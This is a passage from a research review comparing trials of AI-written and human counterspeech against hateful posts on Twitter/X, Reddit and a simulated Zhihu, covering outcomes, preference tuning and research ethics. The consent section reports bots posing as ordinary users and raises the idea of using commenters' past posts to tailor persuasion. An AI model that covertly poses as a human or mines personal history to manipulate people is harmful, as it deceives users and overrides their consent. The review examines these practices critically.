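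Engagement also doesn't measure civility. A like shows approval of a post, so fewer likes may mean that the bot made bystanders less willing to endorse it. But replies to the same posts, excluding the bot's, rose from 0.32 to 0.81 per 100 views. For every 200 views, posts got one or two fewer likes and about one more reply. Podolak and colleagues did not classify those replies, so the bot may have encouraged others to defend the refugees or started a flame war.

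About half of the bot's replies included a link to a source. On original posts, these replies drew more discussion than those without a link but did not lower engagement any further. The bot did not add links at random, and the posts where it had a source may have been more contentious. Still, this result gives little reason to expect that adding a source to reply B's housing figure would make the original post less popular.

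### Human appeals to take the target's perspective

Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, ran a similar trial without AI. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they replied to racist and xenophobic tweets from users who were probably in the United States. They analysed 2,102 of the users. A control group got no reply.

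The researchers compared four kinds of reply. One asked the sender to imagine being a member of the group and reading the tweet. Another began "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and compared that experience with the target's. A third described how such tweets had hurt the writer's friend or colleague. The fourth only expressed disapproval of the language.

Within four weeks, 5.1% of the users who got no reply had deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who got a reply using one of the three perspective strategies. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.012). Of the users who got a disapproving reply, 6.6% deleted their tweet, which was not clearly different from the rate with no reply. The deletion rate was slightly higher for the reply about being attacked oneself than for the other two perspective strategies,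 but that could be chance.

Bystanders seem to have reacted too, as tweets that received a perspective reply gained an average of 0.91 likes, compared with 1.98 in the control group. This result is weaker, with a corrected p-value of 0.08. The researchers also counted deleted tweets as having no likes, so some of the difference may reflect the deletions.

Some senders took down a tweet, but there is little sign that many changed their minds. Of the 418 replies that senders wrote back, two researchers classified 13 as apologetic and 225 as neutral, while the other 180 repeated the hateful message or attacked the account that had answered. Over the next four weeks, the share of users' tweets that were xenophobic fell from 0.6% to 0.3%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

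### Newcomers to hate groups

Most people who post hate in these trials may have done so many times before. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) instead studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit communities contained hate speech. They used a language model to find replies that opposed the hate, and hand checks suggested that about 81% of the replies it picked out did so.

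This was an observational study, so the researchers matched newcomers instead of randomly assigning them. They formed 16,513 groups of three newcomers who were similar in what they had written, how active they had been on Reddit and how busy the thread was. In each group, one newcomer had received counterspeech, one had received another kind of reply, and one had received no reply.

Counterspeech lowered the chance that a newcomer would post in another thread in the community by about 2 percentage points. Hateful replies, which were probably often welcoming to the newcomer, raised it by about 3. The effects are small, and matching can't rule out unmeasured differences. Hickey and colleagues also can't tell whether people who left had changed their views or moved to a friendlier site. A 2024 USC Information Sciences Institute news item about the team's research, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness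 of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, has a much more negative title, so the findings may have changed as the analysis developed.

Much of this counterspeech was rude, and on average it was 88% more toxic than replies in the same communities that neither expressed nor opposed hate. Toxicity had no clear effect on whether newcomers left, but the more toxic a reply was, the more likely it was to draw a toxic answer. An insult like reply C might be no worse than reply B at driving a newcomer away but make the thread nastier. Judging replies only by whether the newcomer came back would miss that difference.

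*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a study of more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, also supports avoiding insults. Hate was lowest after replies that gave an opinion without insulting anyone, even if they offered no facts. Sarcasm could also help, especially where organised extremist groups were active. This evidence is again observational, since people chose what to write, though the researchers used matching to make the comparisons fairer.

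### Asking onlookers what would work

In two experiments from 2026, people judged model-written replies outside any live conversation. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, published in July, nearly 4,800 crowd workers rated replies to toxic comments from American political communities on Reddit. "Persuasive" in the title refers to their guesses about how likely a reply was to get the commenter to return and be more civil, and how likely it was to make the conversation civil again.

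The researchers tried 36 versions of a Llama 2 model and had people rate seven of them. The most promising version had no extra training but was given the preceding messages and ten of the commenter's earlier posts. Raters who saw only the toxic comment and the reply thought this version's replies were more likely to persuade the commenter than the plain version's. Among raters who also saw the background, the clear improvement came from a version that was given the conversation but not the commenter's history.

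All four fine-tuned versions in the human test did worse than the plain model, although workers found them less artificial. The most useful comparison for developers is between the most promising version, which was untuned, and one of the fine-tuned versions, because both had the same background information. The untuned model always addressed the commenter's behaviour in some way, for example by asking for more respect. The tuned one did not address it in 91% of its replies, and 9% of its replies were toxic.

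The training data explains much of this. Replies in the CONAN family of datasets tend to rebut a claim without addressing the person who made it, and the model learned to do the same. A reply that gave only the figure on council tenants would have this fault. The researchers also trained the model on ordinary Reddit exchanges, nearly a fifth of which were toxic. They used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, but a developer who took DPO's chosen replies from the same sources would teach a model the same habits.

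The ratings are only rough evidence even of what onlookers think, because individual workers agreed very little about which replies were better. Automatic scores were no substitute, since they tended to be high for the versions that people disliked.

*Echoes of Norms*, published in March, studied bystanders more closely. Its 52 participants were Chinese internet users aged 18 to 27, mostly undergraduates. They read real hateful posts about gender, race, region and occupation on a simulated version of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A bot labelled as the platform's own then posted a reply that GPT-5 had written. Participants answered questions before and after reading it, and the researchers interviewed them.

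Participants rated the bot's credibility 3.33 out of 5 but the strength of its reasons only 2.84. Their confidence in answering hate and their willingness to take part rose only modestly. The advantage of appeals to reason didn't extend to how ready people felt to act, and neither the bot's tone nor its use of questions clearly affected that readiness.

The interviews suggest why a bot's reply might reduce human participation. Some participants who feared conflict were glad to let the bot speak for them, and several said they would rather like the bot's comment than write their own. The experiment had no comparison group that read a human reply or no reply, so it can't show how much of this was due to the bot.

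### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation can account for their results. The table shows where each one took place and what counted as success.

| Study | Setting | Who wrote the replies | How researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bär and colleagues | Live, Twitter/X | Llama 3, or people in advance | Deletions, and software scores of later posts |
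| Podolak and colleagues | Live, Twitter/X in Polish | GPT-4, with human checks | Likes per view |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Live, Twitter | People | Deletions, likes and later xenophobic tweets |
| Hickey and colleagues | Past Reddit threads | Reddit users | Whether newcomers posted in another thread |
| *Contextualized Counterspeech* | Not live | Versions of Llama 2 | Crowd workers' predictions |
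| *Echoes of Norms* | Simulated website | GPT-5 | Bystanders' ratings and interviews |

The results conflict most sharply on human-written appeals for empathy with the target. In Gennaro and colleagues' trial, these appeals increased deletions from 5.1% to 8.7%. In Bär and colleagues' trial, similar appeals seem to have reduced deletions from 7.1% to 3.9%. The accounts in both trials looked like ordinary people's, so neither the use of a model nor the disclosure of a bot can explain the opposite results.

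Changes to the platform may explain part of the difference between the two trials' results. Twitter changed hands between them, and Bär and colleagues point to reports that it has since become more hostile, with fewer repercussions for posting hate. They doubt that their sample was too small to detect a benefit, but with about 530 people in each of five groups, an increase in deletions as large as Gennaro and colleagues found would have been statistically significant only about half the time. A small sample could hide a benefit, but it explains a fall less convincingly.

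The effect of a reply probably also depends on who receives it. Bär and colleagues left out anyone who had posted fewer than five times in the previous week, and their control group averaged nine hateful posts in the following two weeks. Such people may be harder to influence than Reddit newcomers, who Hickey and colleagues suspect are often only trying out hateful beliefs. Users who paid for Twitter/X Premium, which gives their posts more visibility, reacted worse to empathy than other users. If the poster on the community page complains about immigrants every week, the result for newcomers is a poor guide to how that person would respond to a reply.

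Some of the disagreement comes from treating different outcomes as the same. The Polish bot lowered likes but raised replies, so its trial could count as a success or a failure depending on which is used. Deletions are also hard to interpret, because a poster may delete a comment out of remorse or out of fear that an employer will see it. None of the live trials measured de-escalation directly. Gennaro and colleagues came closest by reading what senders wrote back, and found that far more senders attacked than apologised.

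Reply strategy is harder to judge because only Bär and colleagues tested warnings. If the generic warning's benefit is real, it creates a problem for preference tuning. Warning people that a post could damage their career puts pressure on them without giving reasons about immigration or housing. Raters looking for constructive replies would probably mark such a warning down, and DPO would then train the model away from the only kind of reply that reduced hateful posting in that trial.

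No experiment randomly assigned whether users knew that a bot had written the reply. The Polish bot disclosed that it was a bot and still lowered engagement on some posts, which is slight evidence against the idea that people reject any reply from a machine. Bär and colleagues posted the model's replies from human-looking accounts, so users who realized this had a reason to feel deceived. One participant in *Echoes of Norms* thought that "People usually won't argue with a robot", while others found it hollow or absurd for a machine to declare that it stood with a group. Labeling a reply as machine-written may therefore do little harm to a factual correction but weaken a message of support.

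The age of the model doesn't explain the pattern either. The more encouraging live result came from GPT-4 in 2023 and the less encouraging one from Llama 3 in 2024. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no real difference in its replies. GPT-5's replies read well enough to seem credible, but bystanders still found the reasoning shallow. The leading models of late 2026 might argue better, but these experiments can't show whether posters would listen.

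### Prompted models and tuned ones

Both live trials of model-written replies tested prompting. The researchers gave Llama 3 and GPT-4 written instructions and, in Poland, two examples and some articles. Both models had already been trained on people's general preferences, but the researchers did not tune them further on pairs of constructive and provocative replies. The results therefore don't show how a model tuned for de-escalation would affect a real thread.

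They do suggest what such a trial should include. Bär and colleagues' stock messages did at least as well as the tailored ones on most measures, so a tuned model should have to beat both a fixed message and the same model prompted without tuning. The researchers would also need to follow the thread after the reply and record what the targets do, including whether they stop posting.

Some developers still treat live use as a separate step that needs its own safeguards. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (September 2026), which describes a system for writing such replies, warns that posting them could amplify the hate or provoke a backlash, and calls for human oversight.

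### Consent in live trials

People who post hate would probably behave differently if researchers first asked them to join a study of it. Bär and colleagues argue that the users in their experiment had already consented to public replies by accepting Twitter/X's terms of service. This is a reasonable defence of replying to a public post, but a weaker one of the rest of the experiment, because users who agree to hear from other users have not obviously agreed to let researchers pose as one and then track their posts for two weeks.

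The team had approval from a university ethics board and checked the tone of each reply. After the trial, the team told users what it had done and let them withdraw, and 15 did. The option to withdraw gave users some control over their data, but by then they had already read the reply and perhaps acted on it.

Both teams that used human-looking accounts worked to make them convincing. Bär and colleagues posted remarks about sunsets and shared posts from NASA. Gennaro and colleagues, who also had ethics approval, bought about 900 followers for each account. The teams needed the disguise because otherwise they would have been testing how people respond to researchers, but a company that used a disguised model permanently could not give that reason.

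The Polish team showed that a live trial can be open about using a bot. They also informed a university ethics committee and stored only the posts' text, identification numbers and public statistics. Human reviewers rejected 238 of the 1,282 draft replies because the original post was not hateful, although the classifier had raised no false alarms in earlier testing. Without this review, nearly one in five replies would have publicly rebuked someone for hate they had not posted.

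One of the best-rated prompts in *Contextualized Counterspeech* used ten of the commenter's earlier posts from anywhere on Reddit. Those posts were public, but the poster on the community page might reasonably object if a bot used their old comment about a divorce to work out how to persuade them about housing.

The people hateful users attack also have a stake in these trials. If a reply makes a poster angrier, they will probably insult an immigrant next, not the research team. The terms-of-service argument applies to the person who receives the reply, but that immigrant has no say in whether the experiment is worth the risk.
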